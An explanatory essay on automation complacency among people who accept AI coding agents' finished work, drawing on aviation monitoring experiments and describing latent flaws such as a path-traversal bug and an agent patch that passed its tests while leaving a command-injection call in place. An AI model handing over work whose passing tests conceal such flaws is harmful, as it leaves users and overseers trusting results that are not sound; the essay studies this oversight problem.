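# Automation complacency when an AI agent's errors stay hidden

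## Complacency, automation bias and errors that stay hidden

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system too little because it usually works. The idea comes from aviation, where computers took over much of the flying and left pilots to watch instruments. In most experiments on it, people watch gauges that show a failure the moment it happens. People now also hand whole tasks to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that read and edit files, run commands and return a finished result. Often nobody watches the agents work, and a mistake in the result may take months to show or never show.

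Suppose a developer runs a small web application where customers fetch their invoices, and asks a coding agent to add a download function. The agent writes code that adds the file name from the customer's request to the path of the invoice folder and sends back whatever file it finds there. It also writes tests, which check that a request for `march.pdf` returns the March invoice and that a request for a missing file returns an error message. The tests pass, and the developer tries the function in a browser, skims the change and accepts it. Five months later, a stranger requests a file called `../../etc/passwd`. Most operating systems read `../` as "the folder above this one", so the path leads out of `/srv/invoices/` to the system's list of user accounts, and the function sends the stranger that list.

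Security engineers call this flaw path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a failure to neutralise special elements, such as those two dots, in a file path that a program builds from outside input. A short fix is to work out where the full path leads and refuse the request if that location is outside the folder. One of MITRE's examples shows an equally short fix that fails. It removes only the first `../`, so an attacker can get past it by supplying several. A developer who skims that code sees a line that seems to deal with path traversal and doesn't look further.

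Agents do not always make this mistake. A small test by the compliance company Vanta, *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), checked 24 programs from three recent Claude models for download-path traversal and other flaws. It found no path traversal, but it did find working code with a download address that required no login. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran attacks against agent-written web services, including attempts to read files outside the intended folder. They found that leading agents still write vulnerable code, and write more of it when the project's existing code is insecure. The download function is therefore one example of work that does what the user asked and passes its tests, but has a flaw that neither fact reveals.

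### Complacency and automation bias

Early definitions of complacency described a state of mind. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener, who called it "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Suspicion is hard to measure, but Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review of the research, settled on three features that an observer can at least look for: a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard, and performance suffers as a result.

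A laboratory experiment meets these conditions fairly easily. Participants have a screen to watch, the standard is set by people who do the same job by hand, and a missed failure counts against performance within seconds. The best-known experiment, from 1993, found that people caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Complacency in this measurable sense means checking a system less than its real failure rate warrants and missing failures as a result.

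The download function example doesn't fit the definition of complacency well. The developer monitored nothing while the agent worked and checked the result once, at the end. It is unclear how long that check should have taken, and some critics doubt that complacency is a sound concept when nobody can say how much checking is enough. Performance also suffered only when the stranger turned up. If the stranger had never come, the developer would have done the same checking and no harm would have followed.

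Automation bias, a related idea, means relying on an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, a driver sees that the blind-spot light is dark, changes lanes without looking over their shoulder, and hits a motorcycle. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a driver obeys the navigation system and turns into a street past a "road closed" sign.

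Omission errors can be fatal. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, and 154 people died. Prinzel recounts that the crew had not used the taxi checklist, which would have confirmed the position of the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces needed for take-off. The warning system that should have alerted them was not working, so no alarm sounded and they went ahead with the take-off.

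A developer who accepts the download function makes both kinds of error at once. It is an omission error because the tests passed and nothing warned the developer of the fault. It is also a commission error because the finished code is in effect a recommendation to use it, and the developer followed that recommendation when it was wrong. Complacency is a separate issue because it concerns how much the developer checked, and someone can read every line and still defer to the agent on the line that contains the error.

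### Faults that wait

Dependability engineering, the field that studies how computing systems fail, has precise terms for what sat in the code for five months. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which people often mix up in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the system doesn't deliver correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault is dormant while it produces no error, and becomes active when the component receives a particular input, called the activation pattern.

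The fault in the download function is the missing check, which stays dormant through every request for `march.pdf`. The activation pattern is a file name with enough `../` in it. The error is the resulting path in the program's memory, which leads outside the invoice folder. The failure is the reply sent to the stranger.

Even the failure may go unnoticed. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure signaled if the system detects it and issues a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. The download function has no mechanism for doing this. It sent a file as usual, and the log recorded a successful download. The developer may learn of the failure from a customer whose data turned up for sale, or may never learn of it.

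In delegated work, a latent error is a flaw in accepted work that gives no signal at hand-over and shows up later under particular conditions, or never. A visible error shows at hand-over, through a crash or a failed test. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "latent error" differently. They would call a missing check, for example, a dormant fault, and they keep "latent error" for an undetected wrong state that already exists in a system.

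*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the same distinction between visible and latent errors for agents that repair code. An explicit failure is a patch that does not parse or that fails its functional checks. A silent failure is a patch that parses and passes those checks but is still vulnerable. In one case, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, had to fix a program that built a system command from whatever a user typed. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed the tests because they contained only harmless inputs.

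The human side of the idea comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, which do damage at once, from latent failures, which are decisions or actions whose damage can lie dormant for a long time until local circumstances trigger it. He compared latent failures to pathogens that live in a body without making it ill. An analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear power plants had identified 387 root causes. By Reason's reading, the operators at the controls initiated only about 8 percent of these causes, and most of the rest came from maintenance and management decisions.

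Accepting the download function is a latent failure of this kind. It does no immediate harm, and the person it later harms had no part in accepting it. Reason thought it virtually impossible to foresee every trigger, but held that people can find the pathogens themselves, "given adequate access and system knowledge". The developer had access, since the code was on the screen, but may not have had the knowledge. Reason also warned that his metaphor would be of little value if people could recognise latent failures only after an accident. A diagnosis of complacency based on a flaw that surfaced months later may likewise depend on hindsight.

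### What a check at hand-over could find

A missed flaw is evidence of poor checking only if a check could have found it, and latent errors vary considerably in how detectable they are.

Some hidden errors are easy to find if someone checks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, the agent of Lovable, a service that builds applications on request, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A single access attempt from an unauthorized account would probably have revealed the flaw. Such errors also occur outside code. The consultancy Deloitte delivered a report containing invented academic references to an Australian government department for A$440,000.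 An academic outside the firm noticed them after publication, but looking up the references beforehand would have exposed the problem. Wang and colleagues count 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. That count includes only publicly reported incidents, so it leaves out errors that nobody has found yet.

Other flaws show only under rare conditions. Suppose the download function also copies each invoice to a temporary file named after the current second. Two customers who click within the same second may then receive each other's invoices. A developer could read that code fairly carefully and miss the problem, or test it alone for a day and never trigger it. Ordinary use will probably trigger it as the number of customers grows. Avižienis and colleagues call faults like this elusive because they depend on combinations of internal state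 and outside requests that are rare and hard to reproduce. They hold that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive.

In use, the path traversal flaw shows only when somebody attacks, because no customer requests `../../etc/passwd` by accident. Five months without an incident could therefore mean that the code is sound or that nobody has attacked it. Functional tests also miss the flaw because they check ordinary use, so Sun and colleagues ran a separate set of attacks alongside them. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but when an attack fails, a different one might still work.

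Yet a reviewer can see flaws in the code that using the software would never reveal. Someone who knows about path traversal would quickly spot the missing check. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable C and C++ code that those agents had just written, they identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases on average. This suggests that a reviewer who asks the right question could catch many of the flaws that go unnoticed at hand-over. Flaws are harder to spot when they are omissions. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* gives the example of cloud storage set up without default encryption, which behaves exactly like encrypted storage until someone inspects it. No line of the code is wrong, so the reviewer has to know what should be there.

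### From request to exposure

Wang and colleagues describe delegation as an episode that begins when a user hands over authority and ends when the outcome returns. When errors stay hidden, the account also needs to cover what happens after the outcome returns, because the harm comes later.

| Stage | Delegated work: the download function | Live monitoring: a gauge on a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer describes the function in a sentence or two | The operator switches the automation on |
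| Unwatched execution | The agent writes and tests code while the developer does something else | No counterpart: the operator watches while the automation runs, often with other tasks to do |
| Hand-over | A finished change arrives with passing tests | No counterpart: there is no finished product |
| Check | The developer reads, tries or skims the result, for as long as seems worthwhile | The operator glances at the gauge again and again |
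| Acceptance | The developer makes the change part of the application | No single moment: the operator lets the automation continue |
| Exposure | Customers use the function for months, and an attacker may try it | A failure shows on the gauge at once, and the operator catches it or misses it |

An operator monitoring a panel has to decide when to look. A glance takes a second, and the reading shows whether something is wrong. A developer reviewing an agent's code has to decide how closely to look and what to look for. The code doesn't change, so the developer can study it for an hour, but nothing on the screen signals an error the way an abnormal reading does. A developer who misses an error also doesn't find out quickly.

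That last difference creates a gap between true reliability, the share of an agent's outputs that are free of errors, and apparent reliability, the share that look free of errors to the user at the time. Suppose an agent delivers 100 functions, of which 2 crash at hand-over and 8 others contain latent errors. True reliability is 90 percent and apparent reliability is 98 percent, so the gap equals the share of functions with latent errors. If the agent first runs its own tests and repairs whatever fails, the 2 crashes disappear, apparent reliability rises to 100 percent, and true reliability rises to 92 percent at best. Reason saw a similar imbalance in industry, where feedback about production is rapid and clear while feedback about safety is intermittent and often deceptive.

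It is an open question whether psychologists' findings about people monitoring gauges also apply to people who accept an agent's finished work and may never see its errors. One view is that they do, perhaps even more strongly, because an agent whose errors stay hidden looks highly and constantly reliable, and people in laboratory studies missed failures under those conditions. A rival view is that judging finished work is a different task from monitoring, and that people may miss a flaw because they cannot recognise it, however hard they look. Others argue that light checking can be reasonable, since a thorough check takes time and many flaws may never do any harm.

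## The case that the laboratory findings apply: reliability, consistency and single failures

The case that the laboratory findings apply to AI agents rests on two results. People monitor an automated system poorly when its reliability stays constant, even if it fails often, and they frequently miss a failure that happens only once. Considerable evidence supports both results, though some of it comes from small groups. The claim that hidden errors should weaken checking even more is an inference that depends on assumptions the original experiments did not test.

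### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a flight simulation on a personal computer, over two experiments. In the better-known experiment, each participant did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target, switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level, and watched four engine gauges, a task that a computer routine mostly handled.

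*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 participants. Each gauge had a pointer that wavered around the centre of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a pointer shifted away from the centre, which counted as a malfunction. Usually the routine detected the malfunction, a red light came on, and the pointer was back in place within four seconds. When the routine failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the shift and press the key for that gauge. The pointer then returned to normal at once. If the participant missed the failure, the pointer returned to normal after ten seconds, and no message about the miss appeared.

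Reliability here means the percentage of malfunctions that the routine caught. It stayed at either 87.5 percent (14 of 16) or 56.25 percent (9 of 16) for some participants, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for the others. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the levels as 88 and 52 percent, but 52 appears to be an error, since Prinzel also reports 56.25 percent for the 1993 experiment. The researchers warned all participants that the routine was not completely reliable and told them to catch any malfunctions it missed.

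The participants worked through four half-hour sessions. According to the 2010 review, those with constant reliability detected about 33 percent of the routine's failures and those with variable reliability about 82 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. From then on the variable group detected more, rising above 80 percent after the fourth ten-minute block, while the constant group remained low. Both groups had detected malfunctions at a similar, high rate in training, when they did the whole job by hand, so the constant group's poor result counts as complacency in the measurable sense.

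The rarity of failures alone does not seem to explain why people did badly. People are known to miss rare signals, and participants at the higher constant level had only two failures to catch in ten minutes. But those at the lower constant level had seven, more than the variable group's average of four and a half, and they did no better than those with two. This is perhaps the most uncomfortable finding for anyone applying the work to AI agents, because it suggests that people will stop watching an automated system that is not very good, as long as its reliability is steady. It is also one of the less secure findings, because the 24 participants were spread over four schedules. With only about six people on each, a moderate difference between the two constant levels could easily have gone undetected.

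For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the routine off, so participants had to handle all 16 malfunctions in each ten minutes themselves. The people who had worked with constant reliability improved but still did worse than the variable group. Whatever had made them look less often persisted for at least the 20 minutes after the routine was switched off.

In the other experiment in the 1993 paper, participants had no joystick or fuel pumps to operate and only watched the gauges. They detected about 97 percent of failures by the 2010 review's figures, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable. This suggests that people could see the failures and tended to miss them only when they had something else to do. Supporters of the view think this strengthens their case, since people usually delegate work to an agent so that they can do something else. It also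 limits the case, because someone who reviews a finished change and does nothing else is closer to the gauges-only experiment.

### Repeating the experiment

The gauges sat at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks in the middle, so people may have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Singh et al. (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Detection was still poor when reliability was constant and good when it varied. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the design with an eye tracker and questions about trust, and also found poor detection under constant, high reliability.

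A more awkward problem is that, according to the 1992 report, the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions, and critics have used facts of this kind to argue that light monitoring can be a reasonable policy. Both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain why one group detected more than twice as many failures as the other, but they may well partly explain why the constant group detected so few.

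Prinzel told 30 participants to attend to all three tasks equally and used the same two reliability schedules, with the constant one at 87.5 percent. The experiment scored detection from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for catching every failure without a false alarm. Participants averaged 0.86 with variable reliability and 0.77 with constant reliability, apparently replicating the earlier result, but almost the whole difference came from people who had little confidence in their own monitoring. Confident participants did about as well under constant reliability as under variable reliability, although tests beforehand had found the two groups equally skilled at spotting signals. If that result holds more widely, constant reliability makes some people complacent and has little effect on others, a split that the 1993 averages cannot show.

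Researchers also disagree about how much the level of reliability matters. May, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that people detected fewer failures as reliability rose, but the constant groups at 87.5 and 56.25 percent had not shown this effect. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested higher levels of reliability, reasonably arguing that nobody would install a cockpit system that fails one time in eight. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. Monitoring was severely impaired at these realistic levels, and it got worse as people gained experience with the system and as the displays became more demanding to read.

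Together, the later experiments support a slightly different claim from the one in the 1993 paper. Consistency affects complacency, and so does high reliability, at least once it is well above the levels that Parasuraman and colleagues used. With an AI agent, both would increase complacency.

### A single failure

Even the more reliable routine in the 1993 study failed twice every ten minutes, and most people would stop using an agent that visibly failed that often. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, is closer to the situation of someone whose tools nearly always work.

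Participants sat through a 30-minute session in which the automation failed only once, in either the first or the last ten minutes. One group did the joystick, fuel and engine tasks together, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple test of sustained attention with no flight simulation. According to the 2010 review, about half of the people with three tasks detected the failure, and fewer did when it came late. They were also worse at detecting failures than people who monitored the engines under manual control.

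Much of the decline in detection over half an hour may be ordinary tiredness, of the kind found in radar operators and quality inspectors. People doing the simple attention test also detected the signal less often when it came late, and they had no automation to rely on. People who only monitored the engines detected the failure equally well early and late. The comparison with manual control is better evidence of complacency than the decline over time, because the task stays roughly the same and only who controls it changes.

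Bailey and Scerbo also included a single failure, but spread the wait for it over three sessions instead of half an hour. In their experiments, monitoring generally got worse as people gained experience, which suggests that more time with a reliable system does not make people more watchful. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded in 2010 that simple practice does not cure complacency.

If people miss the one failure because they have never seen the system fail, seeing it fail once might be enough to make them more alert. People miss or mishandle an automated system's first failure more often than later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Prinzel describes an early example, a two-hour air traffic control simulation that Thackray and Touchstone ran in 1989. An automated aid failed once near the beginning and once near the end. Participants responded to both failures, but more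 slowly to the first.

Later studies have produced mixed results on whether the first failure harms performance more than later ones. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave people automated advice in a simulated military targeting task and found that performance suffered more at the first wrong recommendation than at later ones. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) found no such difference among pilots using a display that predicted the paths of other aircraft. Experiments with only one failure can't test for this difference because they have no later failure to compare with the first. In the 1993 experiment, the people who worked with constant reliability had between 20 and 70 chances to see the routine fail before the final 20 minutes, yet they kept missing most of its failures. A visible failure may sharpen attention for a while, but the effect doesn't reliably last.

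Whether or not the first-failure effect is real, there is little reason to expect people to check an agent's work closely before they discover an error. If the effect is real, latent errors leave people as complacent as they were before the first failure, because they don't learn that it has happened. If it is not real, people stay complacent even after failures they have seen, and hidden failures would hardly make them more careful. The effect matters much more to what might happen once people discover an error.

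### Drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers

Most of these participants were volunteers, often students, who used a joystick and had little at stake. The findings would be less worrying if professionals, or people doing a familiar task, behaved differently.

In a 1999 Dutch driving simulator study, 20 people drove both a normal car and a car on an automated highway, where the system controlled speed and kept the distance to the car in front. In an emergency the system failed, and the driver had to take over to avoid ending up ten centimetres behind the next car. Only about half did, even though the other car was in plain view and getting closer. Drivers also showed lower mental effort during automated driving, which fits the idea that they had partly stopped attending to the road. We can't tell from the study how many of the same drivers would have braked in time in a similar emergency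 while controlling the car themselves, so it is better evidence that they relied heavily on the system than that they performed worse than they would have under manual control.

Galster and Parasuraman reported in 2001 that licensed general aviation pilots also detected fewer engine problems in a simulator when an automated alerting system helped them than when they monitored the engines manually.

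Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that gave early warning of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and felt less mental strain. When it failed to flag a conflict, fewer of them detected it than when they worked without the aid, even though the conflict was visible on the radar and finding it was their job. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often than they did when working by hand, which suggests why they missed it.

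Relying on the aid caused both the benefit and the harm in this experiment. It freed the controllers' attention, which is why they did better while the aid worked. A user of a coding agent faces the same trade-off, and the agent's usual helpfulness is no evidence that the user would notice when it fails.

Expertise therefore does not remove the effect, and the 2010 review reached the same conclusion from a wider set of studies. However, these experts knew how to recognise the failures they were watching for, as a controller knows what two converging aircraft look like. A developer who has never heard of path traversal lacks that knowledge.

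### Why people look less

The best-supported explanation is that people with several tasks have to divide their attention among them, and an automated task seems to need it least. This explains why complacency vanished when participants had only the gauges to watch, and why the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less.

If the constant-reliability group was giving the gauges less attention, it should have had more for the joystick and the fuel. But in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either task. Perhaps the gain was too small to show up among 24 people, or perhaps looking at a gauge takes so little attention that doing it less didn't help with the other tasks. In the second case, the neglect is harder to defend as a sensible way to divide attention, and attention moving between tasks may not be the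 whole explanation.

The researchers started from a different idea, taken from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people who encounter something as a matter of routine can accept a first impression of it without much thought, then fail to reconsider when it reappears in the same form. She called this premature cognitive commitment. A first impression of the automated routine holds up when the routine performs the same way in every block, but not when its performance changes every ten minutes. Langer's idea therefore predicts that the groups would start out equal and drift apart, which they did. It also fits the slow recovery after the experimenters switched the routine off. But people who had simply learned that the routine's performance changes would also have good reason to look more often, even if the others had formed no premature commitment. The data do not distinguish well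 between these explanations.

The evidence that trust causes poor monitoring is limited, although most people would give that explanation first. Bailey and Scerbo found that trust rose with reliability while monitoring performance fell. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), which apparently reports the same two studies, also found that people who reported more trust in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall. But trust and monitoring both changed as reliability rose, so trust may have accompanied poor monitoring without causing it. Other attempts to connect attitudes to detection have found weak links. Prinzel describes a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that found only a modest relationship between people's scores on a questionnaire about their tendency to complacency and how well they monitored. A developer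 who claims to distrust an agent is therefore not necessarily checking its work closely.

Researchers have found that trust tends to fall after a malfunction and recover if no more follow. But it falls only if somebody notices the malfunction. If an agent makes a hidden error every day and a visible one every few months, its user has few occasions to lose trust and long stretches in which to regain it.

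### From hidden errors to apparent constancy

Several recent works on AI agents draw on this research. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) comes closest to the argument about latent errors. It studies AI models that omit a danger signal they would otherwise have reported, because their task did not ask for it. The paper argues that high benchmark scores raise people's trust in such a model without making it safer outside the task, so its silent omissions go unchallenged. If an AI leaves a finding out of a medical report, for example, automation bias suggests that the doctor will not find it independently. The paper measured the omissions in the models but relied on older literature for how people respond to them. It therefore supports the prediction that the laboratory findings apply to AI agents, but does not test it.

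Other papers make the link by describing how people now work with agents. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, divide coding agents into six levels of autonomy. At the fourth level above simple autocomplete, the person reviews only the finished outcome instead of approving each step, so flaws can reach shared systems before anyone has checked them. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) treats agents that write software tests as a problem of supervisory control, the human-factors term for overseeing automation instead of doing the work oneself. Its concern is that people will accept a test suite as assurance without questioning the reasoning behind it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way for people to inspect and reverse what agents do on a computer, warns of automation bias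 when an agent is highly competent but imperfect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on silent defects in an agent's work, cites both the 1993 experiment and the 2010 review.

None of these authors sets out exactly why hidden errors should make complacency worse. A short calculation makes the reasoning explicit. Let *r* be an agent's true reliability, so that 1 − *r* is the share of its outputs with errors. Let *v* be the fraction of those errors that are visible at hand-over. The user then sees an error in a share (1 − *r*)*v* of the outputs, and everything else looks fine:

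apparent reliability = 1 − (1 − *r*)*v*

For the earlier agent, with 2 crashes and 8 latent errors in 100 functions, *r* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.2, which gives the same 98 percent.

The formula also implies that when true reliability rises or falls, apparent reliability moves by only *v* times as many points. Suppose an agent alternates between the two reliability levels of the 1993 experiment, perhaps because its work is familiar in some weeks and in others is of a kind it handles badly.

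| Share of errors visible (*v*) | Apparent reliability when true reliability is 87.5% | Apparent reliability when true reliability is 56.25% | Apparent swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all visible, as on a gauge) | 87.5% | 56.25% | 31.25 points |
| 0.5 | 93.75% | 78.1% | 15.6 points |
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 91.25% | 6.25 points |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 97.8% | 1.6 points |

If the user sees only one error in five, a swing of more than 31 points in the agent's reliability looks like a swing of about 6. (The levels in the 2010 review, 88 and 52 percent, would look like 97.6 and 90.4 percent, a swing of 7.2 points.) In the experiment, variable reliability kept people alert. Here the agent's reliability varies just as much, but to the user it appears high and close to constant, the condition in which people monitored worst.

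A user would also need to see many outputs to notice the remaining difference. Suppose the user delegates 16 tasks a week and can expect 0.4 visible errors in a good week and 1.4 in a bad one. If errors occur independently across tasks, about a third of good weeks will contain at least one visible error, and nearly a quarter of bad weeks will contain none. The user therefore can't reliably tell from a single week's visible errors whether the week was good or bad, even though the agent gets 7 of the 16 tasks wrong in a bad week.

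Some direct evidence exists on whether people notice changes of this size. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. After training, the aid's reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 points without announcement, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had got worse. When the aid started at 90 percent reliability, the drop had to reach an estimated 15.7 points for half of the people to report it within 20 trials, 7.1 points within 60 trials and 4.6 points within 100 trials.

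On those figures, half of the people would report a lasting drop of 6.25 points somewhere between 60 and 80 outputs, so we can't say that an agent with *v* = 0.2 looks constant to its user in the long run. A developer who delegates five tasks a day would see that many outputs in about three weeks. But the participants in Tan and colleagues' study knew that the aid might get worse, had the job of saying so, and verified its outputs one by one. The agent in the example would also have to stay bad for those three weeks. If it alternated weekly, the good weeks would dilute the evidence. In the longer runs, small drops were harder to notice when the aid started at a higher level. Within 100 trials, the threshold was 2.5 points for an aid that began at 75 percent. This was partly because participants were readier to report a decline in that aid. By the model's estimate, a typical participant had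 a 31 percent chance of reporting a decline in the 75 percent aid when there had been none, against 9 percent for the 90 percent aid.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats *v* as fixed, but it may change along with reliability. If a bad week brings mostly crashes and failed tests, the user will notice. Suppose *v* is 0.1 in good periods and 0.4 in bad ones. Apparent reliability then swings between 98.75 and 82.5 percent, a difference of over 16 points that is hard to miss. But *v* can also move the other way, because self-testing removes visible errors first, and a more capable agent may do that best on the tasks where its remaining mistakes are subtle.

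It also assumes that people judge an agent by the errors they see at hand-over. But they may also know its reputation, have read about incidents with similar agents, or reason that code with no visible flaws can still have hidden ones. A careful user could estimate *v* and correct for it, though the limited evidence available suggests that many do not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers overseeing coding agents assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. Someone who assumes this in effect sets *v* to 1 and takes apparent reliability for true reliability.

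*v* also depends partly on how hard a person looks for errors. In the 1993 experiment, every failure was visible to someone looking at the gauge, but a missed one disappeared after ten seconds. If people in the constant-reliability group caught a third of the failures at both levels, the 87.5 percent routine would have looked about 96 percent reliable to them, and the 56.25 percent routine about 86 percent. People in the variable-reliability group caught 82 percent of failures, so they would have seen a routine that swung between roughly 90 and 64 percent. Because they kept checking, they kept seeing failures that gave them reason to check, while the constant-reliability group missed most of the failures that would have shown them they were checking too little. The same feedback could develop more easily with an agent, because users can't find a latent error with a casual look, however often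 they take one.

The argument about agents depends most on the psychological assumption that a system whose reliability only looks constant affects people in the same way as one whose reliability is constant. This must also hold over weeks of separate tasks, not just two hours at a screen. The experiments varied the system's actual reliability over ten-minute periods, and participants presumably responded to what they perceived of it. The assumption seems plausible, since participants could judge the routine's true reliability only from what they saw. But no experiment in the 1993 line varied apparent reliability while holding true reliability fixed, so the assumption remains an inference.

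Even if the inference is right, it predicts only how much people will check, not what they will find. In all of the monitoring experiments, a person who looked at the right place at the right moment could see the failure, as the 97 percent detection rate among people with no other task shows. A developer could study the download function for an hour and still miss the error.

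## The case that judging finished work is a different task from monitoring

A developer can look straight at a flaw and still miss it, which is a reason to doubt that the laboratory findings apply to AI agents. This doubt rests largely on inference from the design of the monitoring experiments, which did not test people on finished work. People who share it can cite research on how people follow advice from automated decision aids as a closer precedent.

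### Looking and recognising

To catch an error, a person has to examine the place where it shows and then recognise it as an error. Let *e* be the chance that the person examines the right place in time, and *k* the chance that they recognise the error once they do.

chance of catching the error = *e* × *k*

Participants in the 1993 study caught about 97 percent of failures when they had only the gauges to watch, so *e* and *k* were both at least about 0.97. Adding the joystick and fuel pumps presumably didn't make the gauges harder to read, so *k* should have stayed the same. If so, the 33 percent detection rate under constant reliability means that *e* dropped to about a third, and the experiment measured almost entirely how often people looked.

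With finished work, *k*, the chance that a reviewer recognises a flaw they read, can be much lower than in monitoring. Suppose a developer who has never heard of path traversal has a 10 percent chance of noticing the flaw in a line that builds a file path. That developer has a 5 percent chance of catching it after reading half of the change, and 10 percent after reading all of it. For a colleague with a 90 percent chance of recognising the flaw, the figures are 45 and 90 percent. Complacency lowers *e*, the share of the work that gets read, so it reduces the colleague's chance of catching the flaw by many more percentage points than the first developer's.

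A reviewer also has more time than someone watching a gauge, and can stop to look up what a function does or come back the next day. This argument does not rule out that reviewers will skim the change or not read it at all.

### Two hours with nothing else to do

If people neglect automation mainly because other work competes for their attention, they should be less complacent when monitoring is their whole job. The single-task results from 1993 fit this prediction, as does the 1989 air traffic control simulation, in which the failures were harder to see.

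In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, with their altitudes printed beside them. The students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant constantly comparing numbers. For half of the students, a computer aid announced these pairs but missed two real conflicts, one in the first half hour and one near the end. Each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds unless the student responded.

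Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and students without it caught 36 of them. The researchers had expected students to depend more and more on the aid. Everyone in both groups caught the early conflict. Students with the aid took longer to notice it, 28.2 seconds against 14.1, but by the end of the session the two groups were about equally fast, at 26.0 and 23.9 seconds.

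These numbers rule out a collapse like the one in 1993, but by a rough calculation they still fit a true loss of up to about 16 percentage points. The experimenters had also told the students with the aid that it would miss some conflicts and that backing it up was an important part of their job. Thackray and Touchstone thought this might have kept the students attentive, and warned against generalising to systems that rarely fail. Metzger and Parasuraman later found that experienced controllers with a similar kind of aid did miss more conflicts, so the 1989 result shows only that complacency can be avoided in some conditions.

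The students also had to catch a second kind of event, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. The Xs were obviously wrong to anyone who looked at them, and the time students took to notice them did not change significantly over the two hours. But without the aid, the average time to notice two aircraft at the same altitude rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. The researchers concluded that fatigue mainly impairs the detection of events that take some thought to see. Flaws in code usually take more thought to see than two matching numbers, so a tired reviewer may well read every line and still recognise fewer flaws.

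### Reviewing while other work waits

The comparison with a single-task experiment holds only if the reviewer has nothing else to do, and many developers have other work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners examined an agent's work depended partly on time pressure, as well as on trust and the importance of the task. A developer who reviews one change while two other agents wait for instructions is much closer to the position of the participants with the joystick and the fuel pumps.

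Even so, developers seem to treat watching an agent and reviewing its work as separate jobs. The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues described setting limits in advance, following the agent as it worked and reviewing the result afterwards. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review code and how they approve actions an agent asks to take while working, such as running a command. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These are self-reports from a sample not meant to be representative, but they suggest that a person can review the product carefully without paying the same attention to the process. If so, findings about one are an unreliable guide to the other.

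### Following a wrong recommendation

A developer who receives finished code must decide whether to accept it, much as a pilot decides whether to accept a computer's advice. Even a person who gives the advice their full attention can be affected by automation bias if they don't check it against anything else.

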